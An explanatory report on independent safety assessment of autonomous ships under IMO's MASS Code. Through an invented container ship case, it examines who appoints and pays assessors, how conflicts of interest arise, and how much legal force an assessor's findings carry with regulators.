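# Independent safety assessment of autonomous systems: who pays the assessor, and whether the findings bind regulators

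## What is an independent safety assessment, and who takes part in it?

An independent safety assessment is a judgment on whether a system is safe enough for its intended use, made by a person or body that neither designed the system nor operates it. Railways, defense projects and makers of industrial control systems have long used such assessors, and developers of autonomous ships, road vehicles and advanced AI models now use them. The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from a group that four British professional bodies support, divides the judgment into two questions: first whether the safety requirements suit the planned use, and then whether the system meets them. An assessor can therefore reject a system that meets all its written requirements if those requirements don't suit the planned use.

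Usually the company under assessment picks the assessor and pays the bill. The authority that grants permission may be free to disregard the result.

### An invented case: the *Petrel*

Suppose a shipping company wants to run the *Petrel*, a container ship of 3,000 gross tonnage, with nobody on board between its home port and a port 70 nautical miles away in a neighboring country. Software from a specialist supplier steers the ship and keeps it clear of other traffic, while a human master supervises from a control center ashore. The company has hired an engineering firm as assessor, and the firm doubts the collision avoidance. The software gave way correctly in open water, but in simulations with several fishing boats close together, it turned later than the assessor thinks safe. In a few runs, turning to avoid one boat brought the ship close to another. The supplier answers that no simulated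 run ended in a collision. The government of the country where the *Petrel* is registered must now decide whether to let the ship operate with nobody on board.

How useful the assessor's doubt is depends on whether the fee influences the finding and whether the finding affects the government's decision. The company chose the firm and pays its fee, and the government can approve the ship despite the assessor's doubt.

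Every merchant ship is registered in a country, called its flag state, whose law governs the ship's safety. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that adopts ship safety rules, calls the flag state's government the Administration when it acts as ship safety regulator. As IMO explains in *Recognized Organizations*, the main treaties give the inspection of ships to the Administration's own officers but let it entrust the work to outside organizations. Most of these are classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for ships and certify ships against them for a fee. A society that a flag state has authorized to survey ships and issue certificates on its behalf is called a recognized organization (RO). An RO can issue both its own class certificate and a statutory certificate for the same ship. The law requires the statutory certificate,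 which carries the authority of the state.

DNV, a large classification society based in Norway, also describes itself as a third-party verifier for autonomous ships, supporting both flag administrations and the companies that submit designs. Third-party verification is a check by a body other than the applicant or the Administration. The verifier doesn't need the power to certify, and the *Petrel*'s assessor doesn't have it.

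IMO adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, to take effect on July 1. According to Türk Loydu, the Turkish classification society, the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and above that are subject to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and the Administration decides whether to use it for other ships. The Code is voluntary for now. Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives January 1, 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version. Under the Code, the company is the Submitter, the party that asks the Administration for approval.

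Approval would let the company earn freight with no crew on board, while refusal may leave it with a ship that has no cabins to put a crew in. The supplier has more at stake than one sale, since it will show the first approval to every later customer. Neither wants a collision, but delay is certain to cost them money immediately, whereas a collision costs them money only if it happens.

If the assessor's fee is the same whatever it finds, its interest lies in its reputation and in winning the next contract. A collision may expose the error if it wrongly clears the *Petrel*, but if it wrongly objects, the ship stays in port and nobody learns that it would have been safe. The client will still remember the delay. We cannot tell from theory alone which consideration matters more to the assessor.

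A flag state that approves the ship keeps the registration and gains some standing as a pioneer, but it also has to answer for its decision if the ship hits someone. If it refuses, the owner may try another register. Moving has a drawback for the owner, because under the Code the ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new Administration should be fully satisfied before it issues another. However, some Administrations may be easier to satisfy than others.

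The neighboring country is a port state, meaning that it may inspect and detain foreign ships that enter its ports. It took no part in choosing the assessor, and its own fishermen work in the strait. IMO urged governments to facilitate autonomous ships on condition that "the Governments concerned" are satisfied that the ships comply, together with any further measures needed in their own jurisdictions. That wording leaves a port state some room to reach its own view. The insurer earns a premium if the ship sails and pays if it collides. It has few past claims to price from, so it has reason to read the assessor's report closely, and it could stop the project by declining cover even after the flag state has approved it. The crews of the fishing boats face much of the physical risk, but they take part only if the Submitter, who identifies the relevant stakeholders under the Code, includes them.

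### What the assessor examines

The central document is the safety case. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) describes it as a reasoned argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For the *Petrel*, the top claim might be that the ship avoids collisions on this route at least as well as a crewed ship would. The company then has to argue that the sensors pick up a small wooden boat in rain, that the software predicts where the boat is going and chooses a sound maneuver, and that the master ashore can take over in time if the software fails to do so. Each of these claims needs evidence. Some of it is a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what prevents it. The rest is mostly records of simulations and sea trials.

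No assessor can check all of this. The ISA Working Group advises matching the depth of the work to how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. The assessor must not simply take the risk figure from the safety case, since an error in the case may be why the figure is low. Railway assessors in the European Union work similarly. According to Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, written for the EU's railway agency, the assessor picks the areas it considers most dangerous, regardless of how the company ranks them, and follows each from the first identification of a hazard to the final proof that it is controlled. The assessor need not tell the company its detailed strategy, so that the company does not concentrate its effort where it expects the assessor to look.

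The assessor reports problems and leaves others to decide how to fix them. For example, it may tell the supplier that there is little evidence the system is safe in crowded water. If it also recommended a particular avoidance maneuver, it would have an interest in that maneuver's success and would later be judging its own advice.

Independent safety assessment is easily confused with testing, certification and approval. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines testing as determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. For example, a test might run the *Petrel*'s software through 5,000 simulated encounters and record the closest distance in each. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, stress that a test includes no statement that the product meets its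 requirements. Someone must first decide whether the evidence shows that it does, and may then issue a statement based on that decision. The statement is a certification if an independent third party issues it. ISO/IEC add that such a statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. In approval, the Administration uses public power to permit the ship to operate.

Safety assessment comes between the test and the decision. The assessor asks whether the recorded distances are large enough, whether the simulated fishing boats behave like the ones in the strait, and whether closest distance is the right thing to measure. The nearest term in the international vocabulary is inspection, which covers checks against detailed requirements and, "on the basis of professional judgement", against general ones. Jovicic classes the railway assessor's role as inspection and contrasts it with that of the bodies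 that carry out "standard based checks", going through a technical specification requirement by requirement.

### Why autonomy leaves more to judgment

Unlike a surveyor measuring a lifeboat, the *Petrel*'s assessor mostly has no set figures to compare measurements with. IMO wrote the MASS Code around goals, and the general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". To avoid collisions, the system must be able to act in accordance with the international collision regulations. Its decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", and its actions should not create another situation of "intolerable risk". The Code gives no minimum distance or warning time for any of this, and it defines intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. The supplier and the assessor can therefore agree on every recorded distance and still disagree about whether the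 *Petrel* turned early enough to comply.

Software also changes after approval, usually more than a hull does. The supplier may send the *Petrel* a new version of its navigation software within months. Under the Code, major modifications should lead to an additional survey. These may include updates that could affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability, so someone has to judge which updates qualify. The International Association of Classification Societies proposed in *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) that the record attached to each ship's certificate should name the certified software version and show when re-verification is due, but the form that IMO adopted has no field for either.

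Accident data is also scarce, because crewless cargo ships have hardly begun to trade and lack the long casualty record of crewed ships. A rough calculation shows how long it would take to collect enough. If a ship has a probability *p* of a collision on each crossing, and crossings are independent, its chance of making *n* crossings in a row without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls below 5 percent after roughly 3/*p* crossings, so the *Petrel* would need that many without a collision to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse than a crewed ship with collision rate *p*. If crewed ships on the route collided once in 10,000 crossings (an invented figure), the *Petrel* would need about 30,000 crossings without a collision, which would take 41 years at two crossings a day. Every update to the collision avoidance system would also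 raise the question of whether the earlier crossings still count.

Simulation can supply encounters much faster. The Code allows it as part of the evidence, but not as a replacement for full-scale testing. Its value depends on how closely the simulated strait resembles the real one, which is again a matter of judgment. The ISA Working Group lists novel technology and complexity among the factors that make errors in a safety case more likely. The *Petrel* has both, so its assessor has reason to examine the safety case more closely, but has less to compare it with.

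### Asking, choosing and paying

Because an assessment depends so much on judgment, it matters who the assessor is and how they were chosen. The everyday phrase "hiring an assessor" covers three separate acts: commissioning the assessment (asking for it), appointing the assessor (choosing who does it), and paying for the work. The *Petrel*'s flag state commissioned the assessment, while the company appointed the firm and pays it. The flag state could instead have appointed the assessor itself and had the company pay, or paid from public funds.

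EU rules require a company to have an independent assessment whenever it makes a significant change to the railway system. The company itself decides whether a change is significant, and reviewing that decision is outside the assessor's task. Jovicic notes that the company may appoint any qualified assessor unless legislation has already designated one. In the Nordic countries, the company's choice also needs the regulator's approval. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization that works as a railway safety assessor, the national safety authority approves the assessor separately for each assignment and informs the company.

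An assessor from an outside firm can still be subject to influence. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An outside consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control counts as part of the company for this purpose. A firm that nobody controls is independent in the ISO/IEC sense, but its impartiality is open to doubt if it would like to be hired again. In its *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012), the ISA Working Group accordingly tells assessors to watch for time and financial pressure from their own employer as well as from the client.

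### Four degrees of legal force

Even if the assessor has resisted all such pressure and its doubt about the *Petrel* is sincere and well founded, the effect of that doubt depends on the legal force of the finding, which comes in four degrees.

| Force | What the regulator may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Ignore the finding | Third-party verification of an autonomous ship: the MASS Code puts the Administration under no duty to follow the verifier |
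| Presumptive | Depart from the finding only if it shows cause | EU railways: the safety authority may demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk |
| Delegated | Let the assessor decide, and take the power back if it wishes | A recognized organization issues a ship's statutory certificate for the flag state, which can still carry out its own surveys |
| Binding | Nothing: it cannot depart from the finding | An invented statute that bars the Administration from approving the *Petrel* while the assessor objects |

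How far a finding binds can depend on the party. On EU railways, the presumption restrains the authority, but the company that appointed the assessor may reject some of the assessor's conclusions if it justifies and documents the disagreement. It can also depend on the assessor's role. The firm that doubts the *Petrel* is a third-party verifier, so its finding is advisory and the flag state may approve the ship over its objection. If the flag state had authorized the same firm as a recognized organization to issue the *Petrel*'s certificate, the firm could withhold the certificate on the same evidence, and the ship would wait until the Administration stepped in.

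## How is an autonomous ship approved, and where does the assessor come in?

The *Petrel*'s owner applies to the flag state, which first decides whether the MASS Code covers the ship. IMO limited the Code to ships for which the flag state finds compliance with other rules "impracticable or insufficient". SOLAS still governs whatever autonomy doesn't change, such as hull strength.

IMO took the main principles of the approval process from its existing guidelines for alternative designs. These allow an owner to depart from a rule by showing that another solution is equivalent. A crewless ship departs from many rules at once because IMO wrote its older rules for ships with a crew on board.

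### Five steps

IMO divided the process into five steps, which may overlap. For example, the supplier can test one system while the company is still revising the design of another.

| Step | What the company submits |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, first design documents, high-level risk assessment, approval basis, register of actions |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | Fuller design documents and risk assessment, task allocation summary, regulatory gap analysis, verification and validation plan, updated approval basis and register |
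| 3. Testing, simulation and other verification | Test procedures beforehand, test and verification reports afterwards, updated approval basis and register |
| 4. Final approval | Final drawings, risk assessment, task allocation summary and approval basis, with a summary of why the ship is equivalent to what the rules require |
| 5. Operation | New versions of the main documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change |

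The concept of operations is the base document throughout the approval process. For the *Petrel*, it would describe the route, the traffic in the strait, the weather in which the ship may sail, and which decisions the software makes and which the master ashore makes. The company also drafts the approval basis, which sets out the requirements the ship must meet, and submits it to the Administration for approval. IMO expects the approval basis to change a good deal as the design develops.

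Step 2 produces most of the paperwork. The regulatory gap analysis lists the rules the ship departs from and explains why the company's solution is as good. The task allocation summary sets out what people and software each do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, in enough detail for the Administration to judge the master's workload. The verification and validation plan describes how the company will test the ship. It should cover wrong or unexpected inputs, the functions that the risk assessment ranks as high-risk, and the ship's fallback states. A fallback state is a predefined condition that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. The *Petrel*, for example, might stop and hold position.

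The *Petrel*'s assessor has good reason to see this plan early. If the risk assessment doesn't rank a cluster of fishing boats as high-risk, the plan may leave it out, and the test reports will still look complete. An assessor who reads the draft in step 2 can object to what is missing while it is still easy to add, rather than only checking in step 3 whether the company followed the plan.

In step 3 the company sends each test procedure to the Administration before the test and the report after it. IMO recommends model tests or simulations before full-scale tests of the whole ship. In step 4 the company explains how it has met the approval basis, adds its own statement of compliance, and proposes what surveyors should check once the ship is in service. A surveyor then inspects the ship, and the Administration or a recognized organization issues the MASS Safety Certificate. The control center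 ashore needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

The company therefore writes nearly everything the Administration uses to make its decision. The people who carry out the risk assessment must have the expertise the Administration requires, but the Code does not require them to be independent of the company. None of the eight rows in IMO's table of documents is for an independent assessment. A verifier's findings could reach the Administration among the "testing and verification reports", though IMO did not specify who writes those.

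### As safe as which conventional ship?

The Code's general standard, the safety "expected of a conventional ship", is hard to apply because crewed ships vary widely and IMO did not choose which kind to use as the benchmark. A new container ship with a rested crew and an old coaster with one exhausted officer on watch are both conventional, but their collision risks differ.

Instead, the company and the Administration agree on evaluation criteria for each ship. They derive these from the Code's general principles, a risk assessment, and the chapters on particular functions such as navigation. Each of those chapters contains a goal, functional requirements that serve it, and "expected performances" that show what meeting a requirement looks like. A design satisfies a functional requirement if it meets all the expected performances under it. If existing IMO rules cover part of the design, the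 expected performances apply only to the rest. The Administration can also agree to waive chapters that don't fit the ship.

For the *Petrel*, one criterion might be the minimum distance at which it may pass a fishing boat. Its flag state and the company would have to agree on the figure, and another flag state could agree to a different one for an identical ship. An assessor appointed after that agreement could either check the ship against the agreed figure or assess whether the figure itself is safe, which is the broader task that the ISA Working Group gives to assessors.

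The wording on risk assessment has an odd gap for a ship like the *Petrel*, which has nobody on board. The chapter's opening paragraph names risks to persons on board, to the environment and to the ship itself, but not to people on other vessels, such as the fishermen. Other chapters, including those on fallback states and collision avoidance, do cover them. A careful assessor would insist that the risk assessment cover them too.

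The Administration may also attach conditions to its approval, and the record that accompanies the certificate has space for environmental, geographical and operational limits. IMO's model for the concept of operations gives the example of a traffic density limit of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles. The flag state could address the doubt about the *Petrel* by barring autonomous navigation wherever several fishing boats are close together and having the master steer instead. This would help only if the ship detected in time that it was nearing the limit, and if the master could take over before the situation became dangerous. The assessor would then also have to examine the evidence for both claims.

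### Sailing before final approval

Full-scale tests take place at sea among other vessels, so the *Petrel* needs permission to sail before it has final approval. The Code provides for provisional certificates, which let a ship begin operating during step 3. The Administration sets the period and area of testing, based on what the company proposed in its test plan. The individual systems must already have passed their tests, and the results of any simulation must have been "reviewed and accepted", though IMO doesn't specify by whom.

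The assessor's simulations matter most at this point, because the ship would next meet real fishing boats. IMO also calls for extra safeguards during testing, such as a different mode of operation from the one in the final design. For example, the *Petrel* might make its first crossings with officers on the bridge, ready to take the helm.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, the record of the May 2026 meeting, notes uncertainty before the Code was adopted over whether the flag state or the coastal state (the country in whose waters the tests take place) should issue these certificates. The adopted text names the Administration, which means the flag state. The Code also allows a recognized organization to issue the full certificate, but it mentions only the Administration for the provisional one. The provisional certificate's printed form makes this slightly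 less clear, because it has the same blank for a "person or organization authorized" as the full certificate. The coastal state still has its own powers. At the same meeting, one country reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, and the *Petrel*'s neighbor could take the same position.

### When the ship changes

Several provisions of the Code apply when the assumptions behind an approval no longer hold. If changes in service alter the concept of operations, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The Administration may decide how much work that involves. IMO gives the example of a control center approved to run one ship. If the company adds a second ship, it may have to review the assumptions behind that approval.

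A software update is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier changes the *Petrel*'s collision avoidance so that the ship turns 30 seconds later. The Code calls for a fresh look at the concept of operations after any software change, but the company could argue that the concept has not changed, and that it has nothing to repeat, because the route, the division of tasks and the operating limits are the same. The ship also needs an additional survey if the update counts as major, and the company, which knows best what the update does, has an interest in calling it minor. IMO's table lists new drawings, a new risk assessment and a new approval basis among the documents for changes in service, but not new test reports. The Code also does not require the company to bring back the verifier that examined the earlier version.

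### What the Code contains on outside assessors

The Code mentions outside verifiers in two sentences, both in its first annex. In one, on the test plan, IMO suggests that the Administration "and any organization performing third-party verification" should consider reviewing progress periodically. In the other, on testing, it strongly recommends a high degree of transparency toward both. The Code does not require a verifier, and the word "any" allows for projects without one.

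IMO defined "third parties" as people and bodies that deal with the ship but take no part in running it, such as pilots, ports, vessel traffic services and persons in distress. This definition does not identify who may verify the *Petrel*, and IMO did not define third-party verification. IMO applies the word "independent" to fire detectors, override controls and layers of protection, but never to the people who assess them. Under the Code, software should be "auditable", but IMO did not specify who should audit it.

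The Code has no provision on who appoints a verifier, who pays it, what qualifications it needs or which documents it may see. Nor does it require anyone to send the verifier's report to the Administration, or the Administration to answer an objection. The *Petrel*'s flag state could approve the ship without having read the simulations that worried the assessor, as long as the company's own documents satisfied it.

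There is a case for not making an independent verifier compulsory. The Administration is meant to be the independent check, and a second one would add cost and might tempt officials to rely on someone else's judgment. The Code also lets an Administration request further information or accept a different approval process, so a flag state that wants an independent assessment can require one and specify who performs it.

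That defense works for an Administration with its own software specialists. IMO reports that delegates at the May 2026 meeting pointed out that many developing countries have limited technical expertise and lack the institutions to oversee autonomous ships. Some of these countries may have large registers and few people able to challenge a supplier's simulations. They most need an outside assessor, but the Code gives them no guidance on how to use one. Two flag states could therefore both follow the Code even if one approved the *Petrel* after a hostile examination by outside engineers and the other relied on the company's documents alone.

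### Norway's circular

Norway had filled part of this gap six years earlier. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Guidance in connection with the construction or installation of automated functionality* (2020), a circular numbered RSV 12-2020, covers ships on domestic voyages where automation or remote control replaces some or all of the crew's work. In March 2026 the authority was still publishing it, with no notice of a replacement. The circular and the MASS Code apply to mostly different voyages, because the Code depends on the general part of SOLAS, which is largely limited to international voyages. The circular would not cover the *Petrel*, which is bound for a foreign port.

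Both processes come from the same IMO guidelines for alternative designs and the documents are similar, but the Norwegian authority takes a more active part. It makes a preliminary assessment of the concept, the early hazard study and the gap analysis, and the shipyard should give notice of construction only if that assessment shows the project could succeed. Its officials generally want to observe every hazard identification meeting, and use the test plan to choose which tests to attend.

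The authority requires third-party verification for projects with "a particularly high degree of novelty, complexity, or high risk". The verifier examines the areas in which the project departs from existing rules, and its documents must confirm that the ship is at least as safe in those areas as a conventional one. A recognized classification society generally does the work, although the authority can accept another independent body. Either way, the verifier must document its competence, and the authority approves the verifier separately for each project. The authority gives final approval, even for a ship built to a classification society's rules.

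The circular is somewhat inconsistent about when verification is necessary. Its definitions call for verification documents wherever a project deviates from existing legislation, without the condition about novelty or risk that appears elsewhere. The difference may not matter much for a ship with nobody on board, because such a project is likely to deviate from existing legislation and also meet that condition.

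The assessor of a similar ship on a Norwegian coastal route would be in a stronger position than the *Petrel*'s. The documents must confirm equivalent safety, so a verifier that doubted the collision avoidance could not provide that confirmation, and the application would be incomplete. The assessor would also have somewhat more to work with, because the company must describe how the ship copes with complex traffic, including vessels that break the collision regulations, and must verify compliance with those regulations in model tests before full-scale trials. However, the company itself proposes the criteria for safe operation. The circular has no provision on who pays the verifier or what happens if the authority disagrees with the verifier.

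In Marine Technology News' *USEA Ocean Data One Step Closer to Uncrewed Ship*, USEA Ocean Data reported that the design of its uncrewed survey vessel had passed the authority's preliminary assessment, and called itself one of very few to have done so. The article describes this as the validation the company needed to build and operate the vessel in Norwegian waters. Under the circular, however, the preliminary assessment only settles whether the project may proceed. The final risk analysis, failure analysis, third-party verification and sea trials come later, so an investor would be wrong to treat the preliminary assessment as a finding that the vessel is safe.

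### The several roles of a classification society

The verifier in a Norwegian project is usually a classification society. The same society may already have classed the ship's hull and machinery, and as a recognized organization it may also sign the certificate under the MASS Code.

The societies also contributed to the Code through IACS, their international association. With Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, IACS checked the draft for consistency and proposed new wording in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026). In the finished Code, IMO refers designers to IACS requirements for computer-based systems and for the cyber resilience of ships and their equipment. Those requirements give an assessor something more specific than a goal to check against. But they cover how a company builds and protects its systems, so a ship could meet all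 of them and still turn too late to avoid a fishing boat.

Using the societies in this way is practical because they employ engineers who understand both ships and software, and few Administrations could assemble the same expertise for a handful of applications. But one society could class the *Petrel*, verify its navigation system and then certify it for the flag state. The society would then be relying on its own verification, and any error in it would probably go unnoticed. Nothing in the MASS Code keeps these roles separate. The Norwegian authority approves each verifier, so it at least has an occasion to ask what else the society is doing for the same owner.

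The societies may also interpret the Code differently. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, raised this concern in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* in October 2026. He supports a goal-based code but warns of fragmentation if every operator, supplier, society and regulator translates it into its own framework. He proposes a common engineering interpretation that links each requirement to the evidence for it and to the organizations responsible for "providing and accepting that evidence". Until such an interpretation exists, a company whose evidence one society rejects can look for another that reads the Code more favorably.

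### From voluntary to mandatory

IMO intends to learn from the voluntary Code before it writes a binding one, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Work on the binding Code is due in 2028 and will draw on what governments report in an "experience-building phase". IMO plans to adopt the mandatory Code by July 1, 2030, together with a new chapter of SOLAS, in time for entry into force in January 2032.

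According to IMO, several governments at the May 2026 meeting called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that it might have to revisit that target. The committee agreed to hold the experience-building phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should operate.

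That task passed to the committee's next session, which runs from December 14 to 18, 2026, according to IMO's official invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, the phase therefore still has no framework. If the committee agrees on one at that session, governments will have about a year to gather experience before drafting of the mandatory Code is due to begin. Few ships are likely to pass through all five steps in that time.

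Japan will have some experience to contribute from the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which has run trials with four vessels and two remote control centers. The trials are meant to lay the technical, regulatory and operational groundwork for commercial use. Japan is using trials to help work out its rules, whereas Norway's authority set out in advance what an applicant must submit. Japan has also proposed a standard form for governments to report to IMO. South Korea suggested a three-stage phase, modeled on the one IMO used for its convention on ships' ballast water.

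The committee's draft instructions for December include a reporting template and the data fields it should contain. The views IMO recorded in May on the phase concern matters such as crew training, network capacity and the burden on developing countries, but none mentions outside verification. The template could record whether a verifier took part in each approval, who appointed it, whether it objected, and what the Administration did about any objection. Without those fields, governments will have little record of how independent assessment worked under the voluntary Code when they decide in 2030 whether to make it compulsory.

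## Who chooses the assessor, and who pays?

The MASS Code does not specify who appoints or pays verifiers, so a flag state that wants a verifier has to decide both. Companies and regulators elsewhere use six main arrangements, which differ in who commissions the assessment, who appoints, pays and can dismiss the assessor, and who reads the report first. A client who sees a draft before anyone else can press for softer wording, and a client who can end the contract may prevent an unwelcome report from being written.

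| Arrangement and example | Commissions | Appoints | Pays | Reads the report first | Can dismiss the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays: EU railways | Company, because the law requires it | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Company pays, regulator approves the choice: autonomous ships in Norway | Company, at the regulator's insistence | Company, with the regulator's approval | Company | Company | Company, but a replacement needs approval |
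| Assessor inside the company: the UL 4600 standard | Company | Company | Company, as salary | Company | Company, as employer |
| Regulator commissions and recovers the cost: US nuclear licensing | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, then the applicant through fees | Regulator | Regulator |
| Common fund and random assignment: pollution audits in an experiment in Gujarat, India | Regulator | A lottery | The fund | Regulator | Regulator or fund |
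| Insurer, charity or state pays: the UK AI Security Institute | State | State | State | State | State |

Some entries reflect usual practice rather than a written rule. Under the EU railway regulation and the Norwegian circular, the company has to obtain the assessment and so normally pays for it, though neither the regulation's articles nor the circular covers payment.

### When the company chooses and pays

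A shipowner picks a classification society, pays it for surveys and certificates, and can switch to another without changing the ship's flag. IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) lists a procedure for transferring a ship between societies, and a separate one for its statutory certificates when the ship changes society but keeps its flag. During construction, the society's client is usually the shipyard.

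EU railways work in much the same way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the company can choose any accredited body in the EU, or a body outside it that meets equivalent requirements. The assessor gives its report to the company, which then signs its own declaration that it has all identified hazards under control.

The regulation also bars later assessors from questioning a favorable report on a system that a company has put through the full process and accepted, provided that the conditions of use and the risk criteria are equivalent. This saves railways from paying twice for the same work. However, the articles don't require anyone to disclose that an earlier assessor had doubts and lost the job. A company that changed assessors halfway could get a report that later assessors have to accept.

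Under this arrangement, an assessor is under pressure because it may lose the client's business. The strength of that pressure depends on how much the client is worth, and classification societies rarely publish what they charge for a particular ship. The accounts of Bureau Veritas, a French society that is also a large testing company, give some idea of what the work is worth. Its marine and offshore division brought in €557.9 million in 2025, according to the company's *Key figures*. That was 8.6 percent of the group's revenue, but the division had the highest adjusted operating margin of the group's six divisions, at 23.4 percent against 16.3 percent for the whole group.

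The year before, the division earned about €504 million and the society classed roughly 150 to 160 million gross tonnage, a crude average of a little over €3 per unit of tonnage. This overstates class fees because the division also serves the offshore industry. Fees also don't rise in strict proportion to a ship's size. At that average, the *Petrel* would bring a society about €10,000 a year, too little to matter to a large one. An owner with 50 ships of 100,000 gross tonnage each would bring in about €16 million. The pressure on the *Petrel*'s assessor would therefore depend much less on the fee for this ship than on what else its owner, or the supplier of the software, might buy.

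Classification societies may also sell advice to the clients they assess. Lloyd's List's *Top 10 classification societies 2025* (2025) reports that Lloyd's Register has combined more than 250 experts in an advisory service. The Korean Register is developing a leak-resistant ammonia fuel pipe with the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Samho, and they plan to propose related safety standards to the IMO. For autonomous ships, Lloyd's Register advertises certification and advisory services on the same page, names Maersk and other large shipping companies among its clients, and offers assurance frameworks "to protect your investments and margins". A society that gives such a client an unwelcome finding may lose advisory work as well as surveys.

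A society's form of ownership doesn't remove this pressure. A charity owns Lloyd's Register, but clients still pay for its work, and some of the surplus goes to the charity. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) records gifts from the trading group of £5 million that year and £20 million the year before, which made up 38 and 68 percent of the foundation's investment income. The charity therefore also benefits when the society keeps its clients.

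### How much choice a shipowner has

The market is concentrated, but no single society dominates it. The 12 members of IACS class 94 percent of the world's merchant tonnage and 78 percent of its ships. At the end of 2024, the four largest each classed a gross tonnage of between 276 and 288 million. Together they had about 69 percent of the members' combined total, which counts ships classed by two societies twice. The members' market has a Herfindahl index of about 1,400 on the same figures. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and the US Justice Department calls a market moderately concentrated if its index is between 1,000 and 1,800.

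An owner who disagrees with one of the four can therefore turn to three others of almost the same size. The top two were about 3 million gross tons apart, or about 30 large ships, and in 2025 the American society ABS overtook DNV to take first place. The societies pay attention to these rankings. ABS's *Annual Review 2025* lists the countries where it leads in new orders from shipbuilders or in owners' existing fleets.

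Concentration may also help an assessor resist pressure. A society with thousands of ships must protect its reputation with all their insurers and flag states, and may reasonably prefer losing one client to being blamed for a collision. A small society that depends on a few owners can less easily refuse them.

More than 50 societies are outside IACS, and they mostly class small ships. Based on IACS totals, ships classed by its members average about 24,300 gross tonnage, compared with about 5,900 for other ships. The owner of a ship like the *Petrel*, at 3,000 gross tonnage, might consider either group of societies if the flag state has authorized both.

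The choice of assessor can matter. Tokyo MOU's *RO performance list 2025*, from the port inspection agreement for the Asia-Pacific region, attributes 29 detentions in 22,513 inspections to DNV and 38 in 2,876 to Overseas Marine Certification Services, a smaller organization outside IACS. The smaller organization's rate is about ten times as high, yet both are in the list's "High" performance group. Part of the gap may be due to the age and trade of the ships each one certifies, rather than how strict they are. But an owner looking for a lenient surveyor would still have reason to think that some recognized organizations are more lenient than others.

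### When the regulator approves the choice

A regulator can have the company pay the assessor but keep a veto over which assessor it chooses, as Norway does for each autonomous ship project. The veto gives the assessor a reason to be strict, because a firm that clears unsafe systems may lose the regulator's approval and with it every future client in that country. This only works if the regulator sometimes refuses. If only three firms in the region understand crewless navigation and two already work for the *Petrel*'s supplier, officials may be reluctant to refuse the company's choice because doing so could stall the project.

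Approving a list of assessors is a weaker control than approving one for each project. Most flag states authorize several recognized organizations and let the shipowner choose among them. This excludes organizations the flag state considers incompetent, but the owner can still choose the most lenient one on the list.

### When the assessor is an employee

UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for the safety case of autonomous vehicles. It requires an independent assessor, who "need not be external", according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment is a separate self-assessment, which draws on expertise within the development team. If the *Petrel*'s supplier divided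 the work this way, its own engineers would judge whether the ship turns early enough, and the assessor would check that the safety case addressed the question.

The company doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encourages companies to use a third party, but he says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". A regulator or customer would learn that an assessor had refused to sign off only if the company disclosed it.

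EU railway rules permit something similar. The national safety authority can recognize part of a railway company as an assessor through its supervision of that company's safety management. An outside assessor may also leave some of the checking to the manufacturer. In *Safety of Autonomous Shipping*, James, Chaplow and Palmer, three Lloyd's Register engineers, describe how they certify uncrewed vessels. They consider what would happen if a component failed, then decide whether it needs a review by its maker, the maker's customer or a third party. They concede that this step is subjective and hard to apply.

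An assessor employed by the company doesn't have to win the next contract, but depends on the company for salary and promotion and needs the goodwill of colleagues. An employee who blocks a product launch may be risking their whole income, while for an outside engineering firm, losing one client is a setback. But the employee sees the design from the start, knows which parts worried the developers, and can raise a problem before it is expensive to fix. In-house assessment is therefore better suited to finding faults early than to convincing outsiders that none remain.

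### When the company does not choose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its own staff to review the safety of a proposed reactor, hires outside specialists where it needs them, and bills the applicant for the hours both groups work. The applicant pays for the assessment but can't choose, brief or dismiss the assessors. A flag state could do the same for the *Petrel* by hiring the engineering firm and adding the firm's fee to the cost of the application.

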